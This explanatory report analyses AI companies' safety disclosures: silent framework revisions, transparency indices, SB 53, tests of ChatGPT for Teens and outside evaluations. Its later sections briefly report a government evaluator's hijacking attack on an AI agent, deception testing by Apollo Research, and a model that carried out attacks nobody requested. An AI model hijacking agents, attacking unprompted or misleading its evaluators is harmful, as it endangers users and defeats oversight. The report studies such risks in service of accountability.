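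OpenAI made 42 material changes when it revised the *Preparedness Framework* and clearly announced 18 of them in its twelve-item changelog. In the older version, OpenAI committed to continue enabling external research and government access. The newer version keeps only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and the changelog omits this change.

Zhu found that 75% of the traced changes (230 of 306) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. That share excludes 173 commitments that companies added, and counting those as changes lowers it to about 48%. A new commitment doesn't necessarily make up for a lost one, since a promise to hold more meetings doesn't replace a promise to run a test. But anyone who quotes the 75% should mention that it covers only existing commitments.

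Companies were also less open about weakenings, failing to announce 70% of them clearly, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The difference ran in that direction in seven of the eight pairs. If each pair were a coin toss, at least seven would go that way about 3.5% of the time. This fits the theory that companies disclose selectively, but Zhu doesn't infer intent. Staff who write a changelog may describe the new ideas they worked on and forget the sentences they cut.

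These rates depend partly on how the researcher counts commitments. If a researcher splits one commitment into three, a single vague announcement counts as three silent changes instead of one. When Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell from 64% to 49% and the lenient rate from 30% to 20%.

The coding is the study's main weakness. Claude models did the first pass and the repeat checks, and no human coded independently of Zhu. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies studied. Two other Claude models recoded a sample as announced, vaguely announced or silent, and their agreement with the final codes was only about 0.6 on Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance. That is below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were over whether an announcement was clear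 or vague, so they affect the strict rate more than the lenient one. In that sample, however, the two models' strict rates of 52% and 55% were not far from Zhu's 58%.

A simple way to disclose policy changes is to publish a redline, a marked-up copy showing every insertion and deletion. Anthropic has done this for five of its seven revisions of the Responsible Scaling Policy, but not for the largest, from version 2.2 to version 3.0 in February 2026, which had 86 material changes. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic for explaining at length why it was loosening its commitment to pause development on its own, but Zhu found that it had not clearly announced 58 of the 86 changes.

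### What an outsider needs to check a claim

A complete list of changes would show what a company has promised, but researchers need other material to check a result. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) sorts safety claims into five types and lists what a researcher would need to evaluate each. NeurIPS is one of the largest machine learning conferences.

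| Type of claim | Illustrative example | Needed to check it | Usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts | Prompts, judging procedure, model version, scoring guide | Prompts, instructions to raters, reason for the threshold |
| Effect of training | Training cut toxic answers by 80% | Training settings, reward model, test procedure, original model | Reward model and test procedure |
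| Outside attack test | Testers found no added weapons risk above a threshold | Test protocol, threshold and its rationale, scope of the tests | Protocol and rationale |
| Control | The model refuses 99% of attempts to trick it | The attempts, the rules it follows, scoring guide, model version | The attempts and the scoring guide |
| Overall risk | The model poses low risk to infrastructure | Scope, method, raters' qualifications, scoring criteria | A clear method and independent access |

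OpenAI's score of 92% for mental health answers belongs in the first row. OpenAI identified the two model versions by date and described its guides in general terms, but it did not publish the prompts or the automated grader's instructions, so an outsider couldn't repeat the test. The 65% cut, measured in production traffic, is even harder to check because that would require real users' conversations, which OpenAI has good reason not to publish.

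Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the most consequential claims are often the least reproducible. A researcher can rerun a standard image recognition test with public code, but a company's conclusion that a model is safe to release may rest on a summary. The argument is plausible, but this is a position paper with no sample of claims and no count of how often each item was missing, so "usually missing" is the researchers' judgement. One of their examples also fits the argument badly, because the 94% figure refers to HarmBench, a test whose prompts are public.

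They accept that some material is too dangerous to publish and suggest three levels of disclosure. By default, researchers would release everything needed to repeat the test. If that would help attackers, a confidential panel or approved auditors would examine the material instead. If even confidential review were impossible, the researchers could mention the result but not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release.

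The rule would apply only to papers submitted to the conference, and OpenAI can publish a blog post without going through reviewers. Journalists could still borrow the idea by asking who outside the company has seen the prompts used to produce a safety percentage.

### Models that the public never uses

System cards usually accompany a release, so they leave out models that a company uses only internally. A company may let such a model write code, generate training data or test other models for months. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes 15 questions that a company should answer about these models, covering their capabilities, their uses, the safeguards and the rules for staff.

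The paper gives priority to four of them: which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, how the internal model's abilities differ from those of public models, which safeguards are in place, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Only the last calls for a percentage, and a company could give it without revealing the changes.

Charnock and colleagues recommend a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of a model changes significantly. A fixed schedule would also cover a model such as GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved before release. The most sensitive details would go to regulators or trusted evaluators, and the public would get a summary.

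Like the taxonomy of claims, the paper proposes a standard but doesn't score companies against it. It does show that some disclosure is possible. Anthropic, for example, revealed that it tested Claude Mythos Preview for alignment problems for 24 hours before wide internal use. The paper also describes a risk that companies required to publish what they find about their internal practices may choose not to look closely. Outsiders would have trouble checking what companies publish, because they can't try the model themselves.

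### Rankings, and whether practice improved in 2026

The broadest comparison of openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023. It scores companies on 100 indicators, including training data, computing power, risk and economic impact. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average fell from 58 points in 2024 to 40 in 2025, while the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives a 2025 average of 41. IBM came first with 95 points, and xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Stanford University (2025) describes three groups of companies, scoring around 75, 35 and 15.

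Much of the fall in the average comes from a change in which companies were included. The 2025 edition covered 13 companies, four of them for the first time, and those four scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. The other nine averaged between 48 and 50, so excluding the newcomers removes about half of the 18-point drop. This comparison is rough because the 2024 average included companies that the 2025 edition left out. The researchers also replaced some indicators and made others stricter, so part of the remaining drop may reflect a harder test.

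Some companies' scores nevertheless fell far more than a stricter test would easily explain. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31. Mistral lost 37 points, while OpenAI lost 14. IBM and Writer, another AI company, gained points under the same new rules. Of the companies the researchers contacted, 74% agreed to submit a report about themselves in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. The researchers had to gather the information on six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, themselves, and may have missed something those companies would have pointed out.

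A company can score low without withholding safety results, because many indicators concern other matters. OpenAI, Google and xAI, for example, received no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. But Vishwarupe and colleagues note that no major developer in the index adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests. This gap bears directly on safety percentages, because such overlap can inflate them.

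The Future of Life Institute looks at safety more directly. For its summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it into 37 indicators. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, choosing how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. No company got an A in any area. Anthropic led with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

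OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ in the previous edition, but its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 below the apparent C+ boundary of 2.3. If all seven experts graded OpenAI in all six areas and every grade counted equally, raising about three of the 42 grades by one step, such as from C to C+, would have kept it at a C+. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. The institute also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so comparisons with the previous edition are less exact.

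The five companies that answered the institute's survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) were also the top five in its ranking. Companies that care more about safety may be more willing to answer. But answering can also raise a company's score, because the survey lets it report practices it hasn't published and answering is itself one of the 37 indicators. Mistral, which didn't answer and came last, told AFP that the index did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify, so its objection may be fair for some indicators, but it doesn't explain why the company hasn't published a framework. The AFP article also swapped two companies, placing DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, which shows that the press can misreport independent scores as well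 as a company's own.

Companies published more in 2026. Meta added 57 commitments when it revised its framework, and the Future of Life Institute found fuller frameworks at five companies. But the institute's experts still criticised the lack of measurable thresholds and independent audits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) highlighted another finding, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

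Revisions do not appear to have become easier to follow. In Zhu's data, companies failed to announce 60% of material changes clearly in the three pairs completed before 2026 and 67% in the five completed later, though with so few pairs the increase may mean nothing. xAI changed its framework again by June 2026, weakening 24 commitments and strengthening 10, and again published no explanation.

Outsiders struggle to check results even in the best-documented cases. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside bodies ran their own evaluations. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that Anthropic redacted key sections of the risk assessment, and that other researchers still couldn't reproduce its safety claims.

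### What the law now requires

Publication is no longer entirely voluntary. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, companies can sign a code of practice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act.

| Rules | What the public gets | What the regulator gets |
|---|---|---|
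| SB 53 (California) | A safety framework, any material change to it with a justification within 30 days, and a report on each new frontier model | Quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| RAISE Act (New York) | A safety framework that also covers internal use | Confidential quarterly summaries of risk from internal use |
| EU code of practice | Summaries, where they are needed to assess or reduce serious risks | The full framework, each update within five business days, and a report on each model |

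SB 53 would make it harder to repeat the delay over Grok 4, because a developer must publish its report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and the results. The company may redact trade secrets and information whose disclosure would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

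SB 53 requires a company to explain why its framework changed. The EU code requires a changelog describing how and why it changed, but a company can satisfy that with a general sentence. Neither requires a list of every change to the company's commitments, so Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change and its direction. A redline would provide this list almost automatically, although companies could hide an important deletion among hundreds of trivial edits.

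SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Under the RAISE Act, New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving regulators incorrect or misleading information.

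Most safety figures that reach newspapers fall outside SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, because the law limits that term to single incidents with mass casualties or enormous damage. OpenAI's claim of 65% fewer bad answers in mental health conversations, for example, concerns harm to one person at a time. If it were false, regulators would have to rely on general consumer protection law. They would find it difficult to punish a company under either law for a true percentage that uses a flattering baseline.

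An early dispute over SB 53 shows that compliance can depend on how a company's safety framework is worded. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies' policies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without required safeguards. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity. According to the complaint, OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on its own against OpenAI's intentions. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for a model that could also work autonomously over long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do, but it conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

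A regulator would have to decide what the clause meant before deciding whether OpenAI had broken it. Stelling and colleagues had noted that SB 53 leaves unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. Each company writes the framework the state will judge it against, so a vague clause lowers both the company's legal risk and its score in a document study.

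## Outside tests of products already on sale

Anyone with an ordinary customer account can test a chatbot that is already on sale. These testers don't need the company's permission, and the company can't stop them from publishing, so their work can count as independent verification. They learn how the product behaves, which policies and system cards can't show, but only one conversation at a time.

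On 7 October 2026, OpenAI published its first figures on how teenagers use ChatGPT. The same day, Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, released its own test of the teen version. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until it was safer.

OpenAI had launched the teen version seven weeks earlier. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company places users in it automatically if they say they are 13 to 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18. These users keep using the ordinary app, with extra filters, study tools and limits on sensitive topics. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can receive alerts about conversations that suggest a serious risk, such as suicide.

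### What the usage figures measure

OpenAI said that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours in a row. In nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, carried all three figures. Mint (2026) added that more than 80% of the long sessions included at least one prompt about learning.

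An average can hide a small group of very heavy users. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) summarised a peer-reviewed study in which young users of generative AI apps spent a mean of 2.37 minutes a day on them but a median of only 0.18 minutes, or about 11 seconds. The mean was 13 times the median because a few users spent far longer than the rest. That study included young children and many other apps, so its figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's, but an average of 15 minutes could also come from many short visits and a few very long ones.

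The 2% figure addresses heavy use more directly, but neither outlet gives the period it covers. If 2% of teenagers, selected at random each day, had a three-hour session, about 45% would have at least one in a month (1 − 0.98³⁰). If the same teenagers did so every day, the monthly share would still be 2%. The 80% figure for learning is also loose, since it would include a session with one homework question and three hours of talk about loneliness.

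The result for break reminders lacks a comparison group. If 40% of equally long chats would have ended within five minutes without a reminder, the reminder would account for only about 10 of the nearly 50 percentage points. OpenAI could measure the effect by withholding the reminder from a random group of users and comparing them with users who receive it.

Most teenagers may rarely see a reminder. Common Sense Media's testers sent almost 2,000 prompts to the teen version and saw two reminders, both in conversations of more than 150 messages, which took about an hour and a half. They saw none in three-hour sessions in which they spread nearly 400 prompts over several chats. This suggests that the software tracks the length of a single chat, so a teenager who keeps opening new ones could go all evening without a reminder.

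### The same prompts in July and September

Common Sense Media had already been testing ChatGPT on teen accounts when OpenAI announced the new version, so it had a baseline. Its Youth AI Safety Institute ran the first round of tests from 13 July to 17 August and the second from 25 August to 28 September, using more than 4,000 prompts split about evenly between the two. The testers posed as teenagers on accounts registered in the San Francisco Bay Area.

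The mental health test used 390 different prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided that 201 of these called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific professional or a general medical service. Testers then ran the prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds and recorded what each answer contained. Because the psychiatrists chose before the test, they couldn't pick the prompts that ChatGPT happened to answer badly.

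The last column of the table adds a 95% interval for each change. It treats the two rounds as independent samples of 201 answers.

| Answers to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch | Change in points, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% | −10 (−19 to −1) |
| Referred the user to a specific professional | 68% | 58% | −10 (−19 to −1) |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% | −9 (−19 to +1) |
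| Gave any of these resources | 77% | 74% | −3 (−11 to +5) |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% | +7 (+1 to +13) |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% | −10 (−17 to −3) |

For hotlines, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.33 × 0.67 ÷ 201 + 0.23 × 0.77 ÷ 201) = 0.0445

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of 8.7 points. The 10-point fall is larger than that, so ordinary sampling noise is an unlikely explanation. The fall in referrals to professionals also slightly exceeds its margin. The 3-point fall for "any resource" is well within its margin of 8.4 points. The test therefore suggests that the teen version's answers named fewer hotlines and professionals, but it gives no good evidence that they left more users without any resource.

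The samples weren't really independent, because the testers used the same prompts before and after the launch. A better calculation would count how many prompts changed in each direction. About 66 answers named a hotline before the launch and 46 afterwards, a net loss of 20. If 20 prompts lost a hotline and none gained one, the drop would be very unlikely to occur by chance. If 60 lost one and 40 gained one, the net loss would be only about two standard errors (20 ÷ √100), which is borderline. The net loss for "any resource" is about six prompts, which would be hard to explain by chance only if almost every answer that changed got worse.

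Some prompts also belonged to longer conversations, in which one answer affects the next. If ChatGPT misjudges a user early on, several later answers may go wrong together. The true margins of error are then wider than the simple calculation gives, which matters most for results that barely exceeded the calculated margins.

The overall hotline rate also combines very different results for different topics:

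| Topic | Named a hotline, before | Named a hotline, after |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |

The overall hotline rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of prompts. In a test with equal numbers of depression and substance-use prompts, it would have fallen only from 33.5% to 30.5%. With twice as many substance-use prompts, it would have risen from about 24% to 40%. The results by topic are more informative than the average, and the most striking is the near disappearance of hotlines from answers about depression. On suicide and self-harm, the share of answers with any resource stayed at 88%, below the 95% that Common Sense Media requires.

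More referrals aren't always better. The experts judged that none of 30 prompts about ADHD needed a crisis resource, but ChatGPT gave one for 27 of them. A chatbot that attached a hotline number to every message would pass the 95% threshold, but teenagers might soon ignore the number.

The hotline rate also leaves out much of what makes an answer good or bad. Clinical reviewers found much of the advice sound, and in some areas better than before. For example, ChatGPT refused to help a user hide signs of an eating disorder from her mother, and it correctly treated fainting and a fluttering heartbeat after purging as danger signs. But it asked far fewer questions. Before the launch, virtually every answer to a prompt that called for a crisis resource contained at least one question, often a check on whether the user was safe. Afterwards, 13% did. Answers also became about half as long but harder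 to read, with the reading level on the matched prompts rising from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade.

The teen settings may not have caused these changes. Common Sense Media acknowledges that the two rounds took place at different times, so an update to the underlying model could have produced the same results. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during the second round. ChatGPT also interrupted one conversation about psychosis with a request to pick the better of two answers from "a new version", so OpenAI was clearly trying out changes during the test.

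The testers could have run the same prompts on adult accounts in both rounds as a control. A similar fall in hotline referrals on adult accounts would have pointed to the model, and a fall only on teen accounts would have pointed to the new settings. Without that comparison, the evidence supports the claim that ChatGPT referred teenagers to hotlines less often in September than in July, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT for Teens was the reason.

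### Silent accounts and a three-hour delay

The finding that got the most attention was that no parent account received an alert. The testers created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent account before starting any conversation. They posed as four invented teenagers, one suicidal, one who cut herself and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and contained explicit statements from the start, such as a request for a plan to end the user's life.

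Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said in Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that the company aims to alert parents within an hour, after its employees have reviewed the flagged messages. Common Sense Media reported that AI mental health apps designed for teenagers had phoned a parent within 15 minutes of similar disclosures. Those apps have far fewer users than ChatGPT, which makes human review easier.

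OpenAI objected that the test was flawed. It told Common Sense Media that parent and teen accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts work. OpenAI added this requirement to its help page only after the testing. A spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that "the bulk of their testing may have begun and concluded" before the parental controls were fully active (*ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*, 2026). OpenAI also told Engadget that a technical issue may have caused a delay.

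Common Sense Media checked its accounts and replied that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. None had produced an alert, so it stood by its findings. Its published note does not give the number of accounts in each group, although the strength of its reply depends on those numbers.

Seeing no alerts from even a few properly linked accounts would be strong evidence that alerts often fail. Suppose 13 accounts had been linked long enough and each had the same chance of producing an alert. If alerts worked 20% of the time, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none (0.8¹³). With six accounts, that chance would be about 5% or more for any success rate up to about 40%. If alerts worked 90% of the time, there would be only a 1% chance of seeing none from two accounts. These calculations assume that the failures were independent. A technical fault that affected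 all the accounts at once could also explain the lack of alerts, in which case the result wouldn't show how well alerts normally work.

The objection also covers only part of the study. According to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users*, the testers used 607 prompts for the dedicated alert test, about 15% of the total. The hotline results don't depend on whether a parent's account was active, and neither does the finding that a teenager can delete one word from a message to leave the study mode a parent has scheduled.

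Common Sense Media also concluded that alerts seem to depend on weeks of conversations about sensitive topics rather than on how serious a single message is. It based this on four alerts that arrived during its wider tests. Two came before the launch, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The other two came after the launch, both within an hour of the testing on those topics.

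The dates of the later alerts weaken this conclusion. Common Sense Media dates the suicide alert to 28 August, only three days after the second round began, and describes the account as separate from the one it used before the launch. Unless the testers had already used that account for something else, it can't have contained weeks of crisis conversations by then. The eating disorder alert arrived on 11 September, one day after OpenAI switched on alerts of that kind. Before then, the two invented teenagers with eating disorders couldn't have triggered one, however long they talked.

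The accounts that produced alerts were also paid, while the others were free, and had probably been linked for longer. To separate these explanations, testers could link new accounts, wait a full day and then hold one explicit conversation on each. They could repeat this on older accounts with months of ordinary homework questions. If neither group produced alerts, OpenAI could no longer blame the linking delay. Alerts from both groups would show that Common Sense Media's theory about account history was wrong.

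None of this helps a parent who linked an account during a crisis and expected it to work immediately. Whether the cause was a delay, a fault or the design, the product did not do what a reasonable person would expect from its description. OpenAI may have good reasons for human review and a cautious threshold, because false alarms could frighten families or expose a teenager to an abusive parent. A test that includes only crisis conversations can't show how many false alarms a more sensitive system would send.

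### Why both sets of figures can be right

Sessions can be short on average even if ChatGPT misses some referrals. Suppose that 1,000 of every million teenage users describe a crisis in a given week, each in a single message, and that 74% receive a resource, as in the September test. The other 260 receive none. Even if all 1,000 talked to ChatGPT for more than three hours, they would make up 0.1% of users, well within OpenAI's "fewer than 2%". If most of them instead described the crisis and left within two minutes, they would lower the average session length.

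Estimating how many young people are affected would require knowing how often teenagers send messages like those Common Sense Media's testers wrote, and how often the answers fail. Common Sense Media measured the answers, but only OpenAI can count the messages. OpenAI's figures cover real users but don't measure the quality of the answers they received.

Outside surveys can partly check the usage figures. Gizmodo's *64% of Teens Say They Use AI Chatbots as Mental Health Concerns* reported on a Pew Research Center survey in which three in ten American teenagers said they used chatbots daily, and 16% said several times a day or almost constantly. These answers are compatible with an average of 15 minutes, because someone can use an app often but briefly. The survey also relies on what teenagers say about their own use. OpenAI, by contrast, can measure use directly but knows only the ages that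 people enter or its system estimates.

If many teenagers register as adults, OpenAI's figures could miss them. Common Sense Media tested whether ChatGPT would detect such users, using accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent 982 prompts in which they talked about middle school and puberty and said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never switched an account to the teen version. The test doesn't show how often the system misses real teenagers, because the system also considers how long an account has existed and when its owner uses it. Still, it should easily catch a user who says "I am 13", and it failed to do so during a week of testing.

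### OpenAI's announcement of 30 October

Three weeks after the test, OpenAI announced new restrictions on what ChatGPT tells teenagers about weapons. According to Income Magazine's *OpenAI restricţionează informaţiile despre arme oferite adolescenţilor prin ChatGPT*, which relayed a Reuters report, OpenAI was also improving its age estimates and would tell parents if it suspended a teenager's account over repeated talk of violence. The better age estimates address one of Common Sense Media's findings. Neither Income Magazine nor Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* mentioned a change to hotline referrals or to the delay before alerts work.

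OpenAI's October post also promised a Community Safety Report, which will first appear in early 2027. According to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori* (2026), the report will contain data and anonymised examples of how OpenAI detects and responds to threats, will be updated every six months, and will first cover the second half of 2026. That period includes the launch of ChatGPT for Teens and all of the second round of testing. If OpenAI publishes how many parental alerts it sent and how long they took, readers could compare its figures with the silent accounts.

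The only number in the announcement was the more than 200 cases OpenAI had reported to the police in the third quarter of 2026. Like the estimates of users in distress, this count can rise simply because detection improves. To judge the system, readers would need to know how many threats OpenAI reviewed and how many it missed. The number missed is hard even for OpenAI to measure.

OpenAI didn't follow the call to keep teenagers off ChatGPT. On 1 December it gave eligible US teenagers access to a free tool for planning college applications, Tom's Guide reported in *ChatGPT just got a free college planning tool*. Tools like this will probably increase the number of learning prompts in OpenAI's next usage figures, whether or not ChatGPT's answers to users in crisis improve.

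### What customers can't control

In November 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab published a test of ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta AI. All four had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but they consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions in young people. Similarly, in the 2026 results, ChatGPT named a hotline far more often for suicide than for depression. Together, the results suggest that other companies' chatbots also respond weakly to less explicit distress.

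Repeated tests by the same organisation can still be hard to compare. Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT a "moderate risk" for teenagers in the summer of 2025, "High Risk" in October 2025 and "Unacceptable Risk" in October 2026. The organisation warns that the ratings don't directly measure change in the product. It added new tests between the last two ratings and combined two kinds of assessment that it used to keep separate. The hotline figures from July and September 2026 are more comparable because the prompts stayed the same.

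The product can change while a test is running. A company can update a chatbot without telling its users, and it may give two customers different versions on the same day. By the time an outside group has scored thousands of answers and written its report, the company can say that the tested version no longer exists. Sometimes this is true, and the new version may be safer. The group can respond only by rerunning its prompts, and the product may change again during the retest.

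Some researchers avoid part of this problem by using an API, a connection through which software sends prompts directly to a model. They can send thousands of prompts cheaply and often select a fixed version of the model. But the app adds its own instructions, filters and alerts, and an API test can miss all of them. Such a test would be of little use for judging ChatGPT for Teens, whose protections are mostly in the app.

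Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT through the app with memory on, which is the default, so earlier conversations could affect later answers. Almost no real teenager has an account with hundreds of messages about a dozen psychiatric conditions, and ChatGPT might treat such a user with more caution or become confused by the contradictory symptoms. New accounts avoid this problem but are just as unusual, since most teenagers in a crisis will have used the product before.

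Testers also use judgement in choosing prompts. The invented teenagers pushed back, changed the subject and tried to trick ChatGPT into helping them, as some real teenagers would. A group that wanted a worse score could write more of these difficult messages. OpenAI's own staff also chose hard prompts for the October 2025 tests. Scoring is another source of error, because testers can easily agree on whether an answer contains a hotline number but may disagree on whether it encourages emotional dependence. OpenAI reported the agreement among its clinicians, but Common Sense Media did not calculate how often its raters agreed.

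Testers can also have a stake in the results. Common Sense Media campaigns for laws on children's use of AI. It sponsored California's Adam's Law, named after a 16-year-old whose parents are suing OpenAI over his suicide, and reported that ChatGPT failed tests tied to three of the law's requirements. A bad result helps its case for regulation. But its institute also receives money from the OpenAI Foundation, and OpenAI had endorsed the same law. OpenAI could correct facts in a draft of the report but had no say over the findings.

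These interests are more likely to affect the rating than to affect the counts. The "Unacceptable Risk" rating depends on a judgment about how severe and how likely each harm is, and another group could choose a milder label for the same answers. Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT did not directly facilitate suicide, self-harm or eating disorders in its tests, which someone who read only the rating might not guess. Counting the answers that named a hotline requires less judgment, and anyone who doubts the number can send similar prompts from a teen account and do their own count.

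The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against harmful content online, ran a test in August 2025 and reported that ChatGPT had given dangerous advice to teenagers. Its head, Imran Ahmed, called the chatbot "a friend that betrays you". OpenAI replied, in FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*, that conversations can begin harmlessly and shift into sensitive territory, and that its work was continuing. OpenAI thus acknowledged a general weakness but did not address the test result. In October 2026, by contrast, it disputed a specific step in the method, which gave outsiders something to check. The remaining evidence is in OpenAI's own records, which would show when each test account became active and whether the company's system flagged any of the conversations.

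## Evaluators and auditors whom the companies let in

Common Sense Media couldn't read the records that would show whether OpenAI's alerts worked. An evaluator that a company lets in can sometimes see such records, and it can test versions of a model that no customer uses. In return, it has to accept the company's terms.

Evaluators with access can find problems that a customer would probably miss. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and learned how the system worked. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI later attacked the released product and found two new security flaws. Its staff first thought that OpenAI's other protections made these useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and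 the combined attack worked about half the time.

Access can also reduce an evaluator's independence. METR (2026) called its June assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol an independent evaluation but opened with a note on the limits of that independence. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. Both sides informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions. Still, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR's earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max included a similar note.

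Conclusions that OpenAI had the right to block don't count as independent verification, even if it never used that right. METR warned the public not to rely on its evaluation as formal oversight.

### The terms that decide what a test proves

An evaluator's results apply to the version of the model it tested. METR received the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a version with its guardrails removed. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, tested a "near-final" version of GPT-6 Astra, so its results don't cover later changes. Evaluators often ask for a model without safeguards to learn what it can do. Customers get the model with safeguards, so a high rate of harmful behaviour in such a test is not an estimate of the rate among customers.

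Outside evaluators and auditors often have little time. OpenAI's system card for Astra reports that Apollo had three days, including only two with fast access to a version that showed its reasoning. That was enough time for 10,000 runs of one scenario. If a model misbehaved once in 10,000 runs on average, Apollo would have had a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. Inventing new scenarios and reading the transcripts takes longer, so a deadline limits that work more than it limits the number of runs.

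Evaluators also need records to interpret what they see. METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Apollo couldn't, so it had to compare Astra's reasoning with that of an older model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, but an evaluator that sees only the incidents a company chooses to share can't tell how many the company left out.

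Financial ties can influence a test even if nobody alters the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors disclose these ties and that companies be prevented from shopping for a favourable auditor. OpenAI's summaries of the outside tests by Apollo, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the security firm Irregular don't mention who paid for them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, doesn't need company fees, but its testing of OpenAI's models depends on a voluntary agreement.

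A bad result doesn't necessarily stop a release. Before Astra's launch, AISI found that the model sometimes carried out attacks nobody had requested. OpenAI included the finding in the system card and released the model the same day, with safeguards meant to block such attacks. Unlike OpenAI's leadership and board committee, an outside evaluator has no power to delay a launch.

### What an audit would add

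Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditor would also judge the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. Such an audit is broader than a model test because it covers how the company protects its models from theft, uses them internally and decides that a model is safe to release.

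The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The peak of current practice, recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
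| AAL-3 | A fuller range of systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

By this scale, even the best outside assessments in early 2026 took some important company statements on trust. For example, a company could mislead an evaluator by providing a different model from the one it released, and the evaluator might have no way to find out.

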